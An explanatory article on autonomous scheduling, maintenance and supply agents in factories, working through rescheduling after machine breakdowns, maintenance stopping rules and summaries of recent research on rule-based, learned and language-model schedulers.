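# Autonomous Agents for Scheduling, Maintenance and Supply in Manufacturing: Responding to Breakdowns and Demand Spikes

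## Factory planning, its disruptions and the agents that respond

Production planning means deciding what a factory will make, on which machines, in what order and from which materials. Every plan depends on assumptions about which machines will run and which orders will arrive, and both regularly prove wrong, as when a bearing seizes or a customer doubles an order. Someone then has to move jobs, call a technician and buy parts. Planners, maintenance engineers and buyers have long used software to help with this work, and manufacturers are now handing parts of it to agents. An agent here is software that reads the state of a plant or supply chain, chooses an action towards a goal and carries it out through other systems.

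### One order, from purchase to shipment

A customer orders 600 pumps from an imaginary plant, for delivery in six weeks. The order enters the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software that records orders, stock, purchasing and accounts. The ERP system compares the order with the stock on hand, calculates that 600 pumps need 600 castings and 1,200 seals, and issues purchase orders to the suppliers, who repeat the process in their own plants. A detailed schedule then splits the 600 pumps into lots and gives each lot a machine and a start time.

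When the castings arrive, the manufacturing execution system (MES) sends the first lot to a lathe. The MES is the software that releases jobs to machines and records what happens on the shop floor. At the lathe, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) turns the job into motor commands, and sensors send position and temperature readings back to the controller. Finished pumps go to the warehouse, the MES reports the quantity, and the ERP system triggers the shipment and the invoice.

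These layers work on very different timescales. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary of the main standard for connecting business and factory systems, puts business planning at months, weeks and days. Operations management, which covers detailed scheduling and the MES, ranges from days down to seconds, and automatic control responds in less than a second. UMH, a software vendor, puts sensor signals at milliseconds or microseconds. "Real time" means a few seconds after an event on the shop floor, but in the business system it can mean a few hours after the end of the shift. If the lathe fails at ten in the morning, the MES may record the failure within seconds while the ERP system still shows the lathe as working in the afternoon. An agent that relies on ERP data alone would then buy materials as if the lathe were still running.

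Engineers usually draw the layers as the Purdue model, a stack of numbered levels with field devices at the bottom and business networks at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), official guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, uses a version that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Levels 0 to 3 hold the operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The ISA-95 standard, published by the International Society of Automation (ISA), draws on the Purdue model but numbers some parts differently. ISA places PLCs at Level 2, whereas CISA places them at Level 1.

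| Layer | Its part in the pump order | Time frame | Level (CISA) | Level (ISA-95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business planning (ERP) | Accepts the order, buys castings and seals | Months to days | 4–5 | 4 |
| Scheduling and MES | Assigns lots to machines, releases and records jobs | Days to seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Machine controllers (PLCs) | Run the lathe | Under a second | 1 | 2 |
| Sensors and actuators | Measure and move | Milliseconds or less | 0 | 1 |

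A company rule that keeps agents out of Level 1 protects the PLCs under CISA's numbering but not under ISA's, so the rule should name the equipment as well as the level.

### What counts as a breakdown or a demand spike

A breakdown is an unplanned loss, total or partial, of the machine capacity that the current schedule assumes. A lathe that takes 62 seconds over a 60-second cycle shows routine variation, which a sensible schedule allows for. An oil change on a Saturday that the schedule leaves free is a planned stop. NIST's *Research Suggests Significant Benefits to Investing in Advanced Machinery Maintenance* distinguishes reactive, preventive and predictive maintenance. Under reactive maintenance, the plant runs a machine until it breaks down. The other two try to replace breakdowns with planned stops, which preventive maintenance times by the calendar or a count of cycles and predictive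 maintenance by data about the machine's condition.

A demand spike is a sudden rise in orders above forecast, which may be temporary or lasting. Suppose the pump plant forecasts 500 pumps a week and its forecasts usually miss by up to 60. A week with 540 orders is routine variation, while a week with 800 is a spike. Growth from 500 to 800 over two years is not a spike, because the forecast can keep up with it. If orders suddenly jump to 800 and stay there, the first week looks the same as a temporary surge, and planners can tell the difference only from later weeks. The spike ends once the forecast has risen to 800.

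Real events are less tidy than this. Three of them show where the definitions bite.

A machine running at 70% of its speed is a partial breakdown if the schedule assumed full speed. In *APEX*, a paper on a scheduling system from their company Qunevo, Grumbach and Görlitz (2026) calculate a job's duration at constant speed as its work divided by that speed. A lot with 7 hours of work therefore takes 7 / 0.7 = 10 hours, and every job queued behind it is delayed by 3 hours. An agent that reads only whether the machine is "running" or "stopped" will miss the slowdown. To detect it, the agent has to compare the parts produced with the parts expected. If the plant had chosen the lower speed in advance, for instance to save energy, the slowdown would be planned and would not count as a breakdown.

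*A large order arrives in a different week from the forecast.* Suppose a plant forecasts orders of 500, 500, 800 and 500 pumps over four weeks but receives orders for 800, 500, 500 and 500. Orders are 300 over forecast in the first week but match the forecast for the month, so the spike appears in the weekly figures and not the monthly ones. The plant still has to find machine hours for 300 extra pumps in week one, but buying material for 300 additional pumps would be a mistake. It needs the material already planned, delivered two weeks sooner. Similarly, a rush order is urgent by definition, but it adds to a spike only if it lifts orders above the forecast.

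A breakdown at a supplier can stop a plant's own line. Suppose a press breaks at the company that makes seals for a pump plant, and two days later the pump assembly line stands idle. The line still has full capacity but nothing to work on, a condition engineers call starvation. The output counter reads zero, just as it would if the line had broken down, but a technician would find nothing to repair. An empty parts buffer and the absence of a machine alarm suggest starvation. The useful actions are to find seals elsewhere and give the line other work.

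### Three agents and their scores

Different departments usually handle different parts of the response to such events, and the agents are divided in the same way. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, describes manufacturing agents that work through the MES, maintenance agents that work through equipment-health and spare-parts systems, and management agents that work through ERP and supply-chain software. The supply agent belongs to this last group and handles stock and purchasing.

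| Agent | What it observes | What it can change | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Orders, due dates, machine states, materials on hand | Sequence, timing and machine assignment of jobs | Lateness, time to finish all work, disruption to the existing plan |
| Maintenance | Sensor readings, alarms, repair records, manuals | Work orders: formal instructions to inspect or repair, with parts, labour and time | Downtime plus the cost of repairs |
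| Supply | Forecasts, stock, open purchases, supplier lead times | What to buy, how much, from whom and for when | Cost of holding stock plus cost of running out |

The score column matters as much as the others, because the choice of score can change the plan. Grumbach and Görlitz tested their system on a small synthetic factory with six jobs. When the main goal was to finish the last job early, the plan took 4,800 seconds and cost 30 units. When cost came first and finishing time second, the plan took 9,000 seconds and cost 12 units. Each plan is reasonable for its main goal. The three agents' scores also conflict, since a repair that cuts future downtime takes hours from today's schedule, so a plant that connects the agents has to decide which score takes priority.

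A single system can cover more than one of these roles. NVIDIA (2026), which sells the underlying technology, describes agents for a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, that makes more than a thousand products a year. When a rush order arrives, the agents run simulations to weigh cost, existing orders, supply levels and line setups. In the design NVIDIA offers, developers choose which decisions an operator must review.

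### Rules, optimisers, learned policies and language models

None of this requires a language model. Choosing a method is hard because a breakdown or rush order calls for a decision within seconds, but a good decision takes account of effects hours later. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026) put this conflict at the centre of their review, *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*. The four main kinds of agent differ largely in when they do their computation.

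A rule-based agent applies a rule that an engineer worked out in advance. A rule such as "Run the job with the earliest due date first" takes almost no time to apply, but it doesn't account for bottlenecks it may create later. An optimiser searches through many possible schedules after a disruption occurs. Grumbach and Görlitz compared single-pass scheduling with search on 69 public test problems. Building one schedule in a single pass took 0.035 seconds on average, and its finishing time was 18.4% above the best that any method found. Their best search method for finishing time took 33 seconds and came within 1.7%. However, the quality of the results is limited by the accuracy of the optimiser's model of the plant, and a new disturbance requires another search.

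An agent based on reinforcement learning does most of its computation during training. It tries actions, usually in a simulated factory, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually forms a policy, which maps its observations to actions. A compact policy is fast to apply, but a new machine or a different layout may require retraining.

A language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and an agent built on one can work from ordinary language. This is useful in a factory because much of the information there is never entered in a database. If a technician writes "lathe 4 is screaming again, keep it slow till Friday", an optimiser cannot use the note, but a language model can turn it into a speed limit with an end date and pass that to the optimiser. Grumbach and Görlitz had OpenAI's GPT-6-astra call other software in this way. It translated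 planners' requests into changes to the scheduling model, and a search program built the schedules. When a request took one machine out of service for the first 2,400 seconds, the finishing time correctly rose from 4,800 to 6,300 seconds. The test ran eight requests three times each, and all 24 sessions passed independent checks. However, the requests were precisely worded and the developers knew them when they prepared the model's instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would handle vague or conflicting requests.

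Language models can also handle situations that nobody programmed them for. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents control of a simulated factory with six modules and set them nine production challenges. The agents diagnosed faults even though the system contained no explicit logic for handling failures. In a conventional control program, someone would have had to foresee each fault and write a branch for it.

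Language-model agents add time and variability. In the GPT-6-astra study, the median session lasted 44.5 seconds, of which the schedule search took 16.7 milliseconds and the agent's side of the work took nearly all the rest. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different outputs. Stricter settings reduce the variation, though Bahrpeyma and Reichelt point out that the serving software and hardware can still introduce some. A plant manager may not mind if two explanations of a schedule are worded differently, but is more likely to object to two different purchase quantities for the same shortage.

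These delays explain much of where each method is used in the plant. A forty-five-second wait is tolerable in scheduling but far too long for a motor that needs a correction within milliseconds. CISA finds predictive machine learning mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt propose a similar split, in which language models handle interpretation and slower planning, learned policies handle frequent coordination between machines, and independently engineered controllers beneath them handle timing and safety. They present this split as their interpretation of current evidence and note that faster local models could change it. Köhle and colleagues' agents already work at a lower level than is usual, calling the functions of individual factory modules.

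### What a slow response costs

The best recent figure for the cost of unplanned downtime comes from ABB, which sells motors and drives and so has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Modernize to compete*, a 2025 survey of 3,600 senior decision-makers in 18 countries, puts the average loss at nearly $170,000 an hour. This overstates the usual loss because a minority with very expensive stoppages pulls the average up. Thompson-Richards (2026), writing in a food-industry magazine, breaks down the survey's answers: 47% of respondents reported losing between $10,000 and $99,999 an hour, 29% between $100,000 and $499,999, and 7% more than $500,000. Most of those who reported $10,000 or more were thus below $100,000.

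A larger, more widely circulated estimate is that downtime costs an average large plant $253 million a year. NVIDIA's account of its factory agents opens with this figure, which comes from Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024), a brochure for the company's predictive-maintenance software. It is based on 181 online interviews at large industrial organisations in four sectors between April 2019 and March 2023, and includes lost revenue, idle wages, emergency parts and contract penalties. Siemens also reports 326 lost hours per plant per year, which implies roughly $776,000 an hour, more than four times ABB's average. Car plants, at $2.3 million an hour, account for part of the difference. As a vendor's estimate for very large factories, the figure is unsuitable for planning at a plant of ordinary size.

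Government figures are older and narrower. NIST (2020) uses 2016 data on US discrete manufacturing, meaning factories that make separate items such as machines or furniture. It attributes $18.1 billion of preventable losses that year to downtime and a further $100.2 billion, more than five times as much, to sales lost through delays and defects.

An agent can shorten the wait before somebody orders a part and can move urgent jobs to other machines during the repair, but it cannot shorten the time a technician needs to change a bearing. At ABB's average of about $2,800 per minute of downtime, a 45-second session with a language model would cost about $2,100 if the whole line stood waiting for it, and much less if other machines kept working. Cutting that session to a tenth of a second would rarely be worth the effort. Other delays are larger. Grumbach and Görlitz, for example, cite a manufacturer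 whose planning system updated once a day while conditions changed by the hour, and whose employees repeatedly overrode its plans.

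## Rescheduling after a machine breakdown

When a machine breaks down, the scheduling agent has to decide what to do with the jobs waiting for it. Rescheduling means changing the sequence, timing or machine assignment of jobs after a disruption. Sometimes it is better to wait for the repair and continue with the original schedule, and an example workshop with three jobs is enough to show when.

### A schedule and its constraints

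A schedule gives every operation a machine and a start time. An operation is one step of a job, such as turning a casting on a lathe. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DScheLLM*, state the usual constraints in a form that allows for machine stops. If an operation starts at time s and takes p hours, then:

- the next operation of the same job starts no earlier than s + p;
- no other operation uses the same machine between s and s + p;
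- the machine is in service for the whole of that time.

A schedule is feasible if it meets every constraint. A breakdown takes a machine out of service, so a feasible schedule may become infeasible. A schedule's makespan is the time when its last job ends.

Suppose a workshop has three jobs, B, C and A, and each goes through machine M1 and then machine M2. B needs 2 hours on M1 and 4 on M2, C needs 4 and 3, and A needs 3 and 2. In that order, the plan finishes at hour 11:

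| Job | On M1 | On M2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0–2 | 2–6 |
| C | 2–6 | 6–9 |
| A | 6–9 | 9–11 |

M2 fails at hour 3. B has completed one of its four hours there, and a fixture holds its part in the machine, so B has to resume on M2 after the repair. C is still on M1. A backup machine, M3, can do M2's work but takes twice as long.

### Delaying, moving and rebuilding

The simplest way to repair the plan is a right-shift, which starts everything later but keeps every job on the same machine and in the same order. If fixing M2 takes 4 hours, it is running again at hour 7. B then runs from 7 to 10, C from 10 to 13 and A from 13 to 15, so the workshop finishes 4 hours late.

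A more selective repair changes only the operations that the breakdown affects. Here the agent sends C to M3. C starts at hour 6, as planned, but takes six hours there instead of three. A follows B on M2, starting at hour 10. A and C both end at hour 12, so the workshop finishes one hour late.

A complete rebuild discards the rest of the plan and searches again over all the unstarted work. Here it cannot improve on a finish at hour 12. B occupies M2 until hour 10, so C would finish there at hour 13 at the earliest, compared with hour 12 on M3. In a shop with hundreds of operations, a rebuild may find improvements far from the broken machine, but it may also change many jobs that the breakdown did not affect.

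Planners can also prepare for breakdowns by building slack into the schedule. If the workshop leaves M2 idle for an hour after B, the planned finish is hour 12, and a one-hour stop during B delays nothing that follows. A four-hour stop still pushes the finish to hour 15 if everything waits. *MAFIG* (Zhao, Si and colleagues, 2026), a paper on emergencies in ports and warehouses, describes the common criticism that protecting a schedule against unlikely events makes it perform worse on all the days when they do not happen. In the workshop, the slack adds an hour to the schedule on every trouble-free day.

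Whether to delay everything or move C depends on the repair time, r hours. Delaying everything finishes the work at hour 11 + r. Moving C finishes it at hour 12 for any repair of up to 4 hours, because C ends on M3 at hour 12 and A is done on M2 by then. Moving C therefore finishes the work sooner only if the repair takes more than one hour.

| Repair time | Delay everything | Move C to M3 |
|---|---|---|
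| 30 minutes | 11.5 | 12 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 12 |
| 2 hours | 13 | 12 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 12 |

An agent planning at hour 3 has only an estimate of r, based on the diagnosis and repair records covered in the next section. Moving C for a trivial repair wastes at most an hour, while waiting out a four-hour repair wastes three. If a half-hour repair and a four-hour repair are equally likely, the average repair time is 2.25 hours. Waiting then finishes at hour 13.25 on average, so the agent should move C, even though there is an even chance that waiting would have been faster.

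The agent may be able to wait past hour 3 to decide. C stays on M1 until hour 6, so if M3 needs no preparation, the agent can watch the repair until then. By hour 6 it knows whether M2 is running again and how much of B remains. If M3 needs three hours of setup, the agent has to decide at hour 3, using only the estimate. A good rescheduling agent therefore tracks how long each decision can wait. It also tracks the latest estimate, since other agents may be acting on an outdated one.

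### The cost of changing the plan

Schedule instability is how much successive schedules differ, counted in operations moved or start times changed. A schedule can be more stable by one count and less stable by the other. For the four-hour repair, delaying everything moves no operation to another machine but starts both C and A four hours late. Moving C changes one machine assignment and starts A one hour late. Machine changes will matter more in a plant where each job needs its own fixtures, and start times will matter more in one that times its deliveries to the hour.

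A simple objective adds the two concerns together:

J = (new finishing time − old finishing time) + λ × (operations moved to another machine)

The agent picks the schedule with the lowest J. The weight λ is the number of hours of delay that the plant would accept to avoid one move. If λ is 2, moving C scores 1 + 2 = 3, while delaying everything scores r. Moving C is now better only if the repair takes more than three hours, compared with one hour before.

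A penalty for moving jobs discourages changes that waste preparation or only respond to noise in the estimates. By the time a job starts, people have usually brought its material to the machine, fitted the tools and arranged for an operator. Each change of plan undoes some of that work, and part-finished goods travel back and forth or pile up in the wrong place. Suppose the estimate for M2 wavers between 50 and 70 minutes. Without a penalty, the best plan switches each time the estimate crosses one hour, and the workshop prepares M3, stands it down and prepares it again to save ten minutes. Operators who see this happen a few times will stop following the schedule.

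Plants limit churn with a rescheduling policy, a rule for when to replan. A periodic policy replans at fixed times, such as the start of each shift. An event-driven policy replans after a breakdown or a rush order. Many plants combine the two. They can also freeze the next few hours of the schedule, or require a minimum gain before changing it, which has much the same effect as λ.

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, tested a more detailed objective. It assigns 1 penalty point for each operation edited, 5 for each job touched, 1 for each move of work in progress (part-finished goods) and 10 for each change in a machine's sequence, and adds the change in finishing time. They broke one machine in each of six scheduling problems and compared a local repair with a complete rebuild. Both methods restored a feasible schedule every time. The local repair edited 7.2 operations on average and the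 rebuild 59.8. The combined penalty was 58.0 for the local repair and 161.8 for the rebuild.

The rebuild, however, brought the finishing time forward by a median of 654 time units, compared with no change for the local repair. The original schedule must have been poor if the rebuilt one ended much earlier despite the breakdown, so a plant that starts from a well-optimised schedule has less to gain from a rebuild. The ranking also depends on the weights, and it reverses when there is no penalty for disturbance.

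### Solvers, dispatching rules and reinforcement learning

An exact solver searches the possible schedules and discards whole groups of them once it can show that none beats the best found so far. It does this using bounds, such as the one above that C cannot finish before hour 12. If the search finishes, it proves that no better schedule exists. Finishing is hard in large shops, because 20 jobs at a single machine can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways. The solver then usually stops at a time limit and returns the best schedule it has found, with a bound on how much better any other could be.

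Dispatching rules avoid the search. Whenever a job or machine becomes free, the rule picks the next step from the current state, so after a breakdown there is no long plan to fix. One such rule is "send each job to the machine that will finish it first". With a four-hour repair, it sends C to M3, because C would finish there at hour 12 and on M2 at hour 13, and the workshop finishes at hour 12. With a two-hour repair, C would finish at hour 11 on M2 and at hour 12 on M3. The rule keeps C on M2 because it compares only C's finish times and ignores the effect on A. A then has to queue or use the slow machine, and either way the workshop finishes at hour 13 instead of 12.

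The goal of reinforcement learning here is a policy that is as fast as a dispatching rule but has some foresight. *SLAB* (2026) tested this for factories that make prefabricated building modules, with a learned policy and three dispatching rules replanning from the same disrupted states. With 10 modules, the average finish after a breakdown was 210.9 hours for the policy and between 211.1 and 212.5 for the rules, and the policy's difference from the two better rules was not statistically significant. With 50 modules, where a short-sighted choice can delay more jobs, the policy finished earlier on every order after every type of disturbance, and the better of those two rules finished about 10 to 12 hours later on average. The policy also changed fewer operations at both sizes.

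*A Negotiation-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Scheduling* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2025) gives each machine its own agent. Each job's announcement lists the process it needs, its deadline, priority and processing time. Each agent replies with a bid that covers its machine's current load, reliability, setup time and cost, and it may offer to reconfigure the machine for a process that the machine does not normally perform. A neural network scores the bids, and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The agents train together on a shared reward and then each acts on local information.

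The simulated plant had five machines and 50 jobs, and one machine failed at the start. Sekar and Nezamoddini compared four versions of the system:

| Version | Finishing time after the breakdown | Utilisation | Reconfigurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither negotiation nor reconfiguration | Could not finish | – | – |
| Negotiation only | Could not finish | – | – |
| Reconfiguration only | 2,579 | 50.6% | 96 |
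| Both | 2,180 | 59.9% | 22 |

Two of the versions failed because no other machine could perform the lost machine's processes. Their failure supports the case for flexible equipment but is weak evidence about learning. Comparing the two versions that finished is more useful. Negotiation cut the finishing time by 15.5%, mainly by avoiding needless reconfigurations.

The paper's main claim is that utilisation fell only from 60.0% to 59.9% although the plant had lost 12.5% of its capacity. But one machine in five is 20% of the machines, and 12.5% would be one in eight. Utilisation multiplied by finishing time is about 1,305 in every completed run, with or without the breakdown, so the utilisation figure adds no information beyond the finishing time, which barely changed. The plant could absorb the loss because it had spare machine time.

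In a separate comparison of scheduling methods, the negotiating system had the shortest average finishing time, 285 against 347 for an earliest-due-date rule. But its total lateness was 66, against 44 for the rule and 57 for random assignment. These results contradict the claim in the paper's text that the system had the lowest lateness. A plant that pays penalties for late orders would have done better with the earliest-due-date rule.

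### ALAS: checking and repairing a language model's plan

A language model can write a schedule directly as text, but it may book a machine twice or lose track of what has already happened. ALAS, a system from Stanford University, surrounds the model with software meant to catch such errors. It appeared in two versions, first in Chang and Geng (2025) and later in a revision, Geng and Chang (2025).

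In ALAS, a language model drafts a schedule and a separate validator checks it for faults such as operations out of order or two jobs on one machine at the same time. The validator works from a short, fresh context without the planner's reasoning, because a model that reviews its own work in the same conversation tends to approve its own mistakes. ALAS records each accepted state in a versioned log. After a disruption, the agents use the log to find which operations have finished and which depend on the failed machine, and they can return to an earlier state if a repair goes wrong.

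The schedule repair has two phases. Chang and Gerng illustrate them with five jobs on three machines, planned to finish at time 19. One machine stops from time 5 to time 8. In the first phase, local compensation, that machine's agent delays the affected operation and notifies the next machine's agent, which delays its own operations and passes the message on. No operation moves earlier, and the finish slips seven units to time 26. Three of those units are downtime and four are knock-on delay.

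The second phase reorders the queues. On the failed machine, the agent moves two jobs' final operations to the back, where no other operation waits for them. This lets two operations that feed other machines move forward by seven units. Starting work earlier may require moving part-finished goods ahead of plan, so ALAS adds a penalty, in this case one unit. The gain exceeds the penalty, so the agent accepts the change, and the finish time drops to 22. The agents stop when no further change has a gain that exceeds its penalty. In the later version, the validator checks the result again, and if local repair fails, the system allows changes to more of the schedule or rebuilds all of it.

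Chang and Gerng's main breakdown test used public job-shop problems, in which each job has its own route through the machines, with 20 to 50 jobs on 15 to 20 machines. They simulated 20 random machine failures. ALAS's schedules took on average 19.8% longer than the best known schedules, the smallest gap of any method compared. The test compared ALAS with dispatching rules, evolved rules, reinforcement learning and another method based on language models. It did not include an exact solver, although Chang and Gerng concede that classical solvers beat language models on undisturbed problems. In their five-job example, a classical hybrid method had produced the original schedule.

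The later version reports 83.7% success across five families of problems, where success means that the system returned a result. To reach that figure, Geng and Chang chose the best-performing language model for each family after seeing the results. With one model used throughout, the picture is different:

| Language model | Success alone | Success with ALAS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 66.7% |
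| Claude 4 | 4.4% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

ALAS greatly improved one model's results but made little difference to the other three. These runs tested only planning, with no disruptions. Geng and Chang's tests with parts of the system removed are more encouraging. The GPT-4o version's optimality score fell from 98.1% to 25.4% without the validator, and to 45.4% without repair. But that score cannot be a share of all runs, because in the main results a system that succeeded only 66.7% of the time scored 96.7%.

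Chang and Geng later revised one of their conclusions. According to their 2025 paper, local repair delays completion less than a complete rebuild does, but in *Mnemosyne* the rebuild finished earlier and local repair was more stable. *Mnemosyne* also moves the final check from the language model to ordinary code. In a small trial, four language models made 40 proposals for repairing plans already under way. The code rejected 16, some because they changed more of the plan than the rules allowed, and let no invalid change through. Chang and Geng conclude that language models are not reliable repair planners, but that a plant can safely use their proposals if such a check includes every constraint that matters.

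### Schedules from fine-tuned and general models

*DScheLLM* trains a language model specifically for rescheduling. Zhang and colleagues had a solver generate 20,000 examples of small problems with disruptions, and used them to fine-tune a Huawei model with 7 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model has two modes. In fast mode, it writes the revised schedule itself. In slow mode, meant for several disruptions at once, it works through them one by one, writes an updated description of the problem and passes that to a solver.

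The test used a classic problem with six jobs and six machines, with 30 disrupted cases for each mode. In fast mode, 73% of the schedules were feasible and 47% were optimal. The other 27% would have been impossible to run, even though the problem is small enough for a solver to handle exactly. In slow mode, the solver could read all the outputs, but they were not necessarily correct, since a wrong repair time in the right format would also be readable. When the model had to pick the mode itself, it used slow mode for only a third of the complex cases and tried to write the schedule itself in the rest.

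General-purpose language models do better when they make one decision at a time. *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tested ten of them on dispatching jobs in 70 simulated shops with breakdowns and new arrivals. The simulator offered only permitted actions, so double-booking was impossible. The models' average results ranged from 1.01% to 1.93% worse than the best schedule that any method found. Among 24 fixed dispatching rules, the best was 1.11% worse, the median 1.94% and the worst 51.52%. The difference between the best language model and the best rule was not statistically significant, and the rule needs very little computation.

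More information did not always help. With summary statistics about the shop, a model that reasoned step by step came within 0.65% of the best schedule. When it was also given the full structure of the problem, the gap grew to 1.66%. Access to simulation tools tripled the amount of text the model processed without improving the result. Most of the models were small or fast ones from 2025, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, so current models can do at least this well. Neither these results nor the ALAS results compare a leading 2026 model with an exact solver on the same breakdowns.

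### Should the language model call a solver?

Many researchers would say that a language model should translate the situation into a formal problem and leave the scheduling to a solver. One broken constraint can make an entire schedule useless. A solver's schedule satisfies every constraint it is given, while *DScheLLM*'s fast mode broke at least one in about a quarter of its cases. A solver can also prove that its answer is the best available, or bound how far off it may be. It is fast, too. In Grumbach and Görlitz's tests, the search took only a tiny fraction of each session.

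Research outside manufacturing offers some support for this. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compares ways of revising travel itineraries after cancellations and similar disruptions. A Gemini model paired with a solver had the highest success rate when several disruptions struck together. For single disruptions, a method that repaired the plan locally did about as well overall and preserved more of the original itinerary, a trade-off that factories also face.

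A solver, however, solves only the problem it is given. Suppose a language model describes the workshop correctly except that it leaves out the fixture that holds B in M2. For a two-hour repair, the solver would restart B on M3, report a finish at hour 11, and prove that this schedule is optimal for the workshop as described. The real workshop cannot run that schedule, and the best one it can run finishes at hour 12.

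Errors of this sort are common in weaker models. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) tested small language models on writing solver programs from written problem descriptions. The models reached a feasible schedule in 53% of 100 job-shop problems, but in only 7% of one kind of project-scheduling problem and 5% of another. GPT-6-astra avoided such errors in Grumbach and Görlitz's tests, where it only had to adjust an existing formulation. It is safer for engineers to build and test the plant's formal description in advance, so that during a breakdown the language model changes only a few values, such as the repair time.

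The best reply to the case for solvers is that a language model can do its work before the breakdown. Cao, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning*, built a system in which simple dispatching rules run the shop in real time while a language model writes, tests and improves those rules in the background, so the shop can respond to a machine failure without waiting for a model or a search. The system beat leading reinforcement-learning methods and other language-model schedulers on three sets of problems. Those competitors are not exact solvers, so the result does not show that a plant with a good solver and half a minute to run it should stop using it.

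Even in this reply, something other than the language model produces the schedule. A language model can still schedule directly if independent code checks every constraint and a rule or solver takes over when the check fails, because checking a schedule is far easier than finding a good one. For most plants, though, the stronger reason to include a language model is still that it can read technicians' notes. If a technician writes that repairing M2 will take "an hour, three if the seal has gone", the model can turn the note into two possible repair times. If both are equally likely, the average is two hours, and any method above that looks beyond the next job will send C to M3.

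## Deciding when to stop and repair a machine

Rescheduling starts after a machine fails. A maintenance agent can sometimes act sooner, because many machines vibrate more, run hotter or draw more current for days before they break. Measuring these signs while the machine runs is called condition monitoring. The agent needs a way to weigh the production lost by stopping a healthy machine against the risk of a breakdown if a failing one keeps running.

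### From a vibration alarm to a work order

Getting from a sensor reading to a repair involves four separate tasks: detecting an anomaly, diagnosing its cause, predicting the machine's remaining life and deciding what to do. An agent can do one of these well and the next badly. Suppose that on a Tuesday morning the vibration of lathe 4 in the pump plant rises from its usual 2 millimetres per second to 5, above the alarm limit of 4.5.

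The alarm has detected an anomaly, which is a reading outside the normal range. Plants can take the limits of that range from a standard such as ISO 10816, which covers vibration measured on a machine's non-rotating parts. A worn bearing could have caused the reading, but so could a badly clamped casting or a loose sensor.

To diagnose the cause, the agent computes the vibration's spectrum, which shows how strong the vibration is at each frequency. IBM's *AssetOpsBench*, an open collection of maintenance agents and test tasks, includes tools for this. If a bearing's outer ring has a damaged spot, each ball makes a small knock as it rolls over the spot. An engineer can use the bearing's dimensions and the shaft's speed to calculate the frequency of the knocks. On lathe 4, the agent finds a peak at that frequency and concludes that the outer ring is damaged.

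The agent next predicts the machine's remaining useful life, the time until the machine can no longer do its job. It estimates a 5% chance of failure before Saturday and a 40% chance before the following Saturday, based on how quickly earlier bearings deteriorated.

The decision also depends on costs. Suppose a new bearing and four hours of labour cost $2,000. The lathe is free on Saturday, but a repair on Tuesday would also lose four hours of production at $500 an hour, for a total of $4,000. A breakdown would cost $20,000, counting a damaged spindle, a day of lost output and late orders. Waiting until this Saturday costs $2,900 on average, since there is a 95% chance of paying $2,000 and a 5% chance of paying $20,000. Waiting another week costs $9,200 on average. The agent therefore chooses this Saturday and issues a work order:

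| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Lathe 4, front spindle bearing |
| Fault | Wear on outer ring, diagnosed from vibration |
| Parts | One bearing set, one seal |
| Labour | One technician, four hours |
| Time slot | Saturday, 08:00–12:00 |
| Check before closing | Vibration below 2.5 mm/s in a test run |

The scheduling agent now has to keep the lathe free on Saturday morning, and the supply agent has to get the bearing to the plant by Friday. If the supplier cannot deliver until Monday, the maintenance agent has to redo the calculation.

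Real work orders are often much less complete. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) studied the records of 11 chillers, machines that cool water for air conditioning. People had written many of the orders by hand, with jargon, missing details and no fault codes. Zhou and Patel used a language model and an ISO standard to draw up 137 codes for faults and maintenance tasks, and labelled the old orders with them. Their agent writes and runs code to count recurring faults, forecast work orders, recommend new ones from alerts, and group jobs that could be done during the same stop. The orders also list estimated and actual labour hours, which a scheduling agent needs to estimate repair times. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a similar system inside a commercial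 maintenance product. That system reports gaps in the records alongside its recommendations.

### The stopping rule

The Saturday decision relied on a detailed estimate of the bearing's remaining life. Often an agent has only an alarm, and has to choose between stopping the machine now and letting it run. Let p be the probability that the machine fails if it keeps running. Running then costs p × (cost of a breakdown) on average, while stopping costs the same amount whether or not the machine would have failed. Stopping is cheaper if:

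p > cost of a planned stop / cost of a breakdown

The agent still needs a value for p, and it can't get one from a detector's accuracy alone. Suppose that out of 1,000 machine-days, 10 come just before a failure. The detector catches 90% of these, which gives 9 real alarms. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 990 days, which gives about 50 more. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alarms are real, so p is about 15%. It is this low even with a fairly good detector because healthy days far outnumber days just before a failure.

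If a planned stop costs $2,000 and a breakdown $20,000, the threshold is 10%, and the agent should stop the machine. If the stop costs $4,000, the threshold is 20%, and the agent should let it run. On lathe 4, the same alarm would justify a stop on a day with four idle hours but not on a fully booked one. The totals for the 1,000 machine-days show the difference:

| Policy | Total if a stop costs $2,000 | Total if a stop costs $4,000 |
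|---|---|---|
| Never stop | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Stop on every alarm | $137,000 | $254,000 |
| Inspect on every alarm, stop if it is real | $67,250 | $85,250 |

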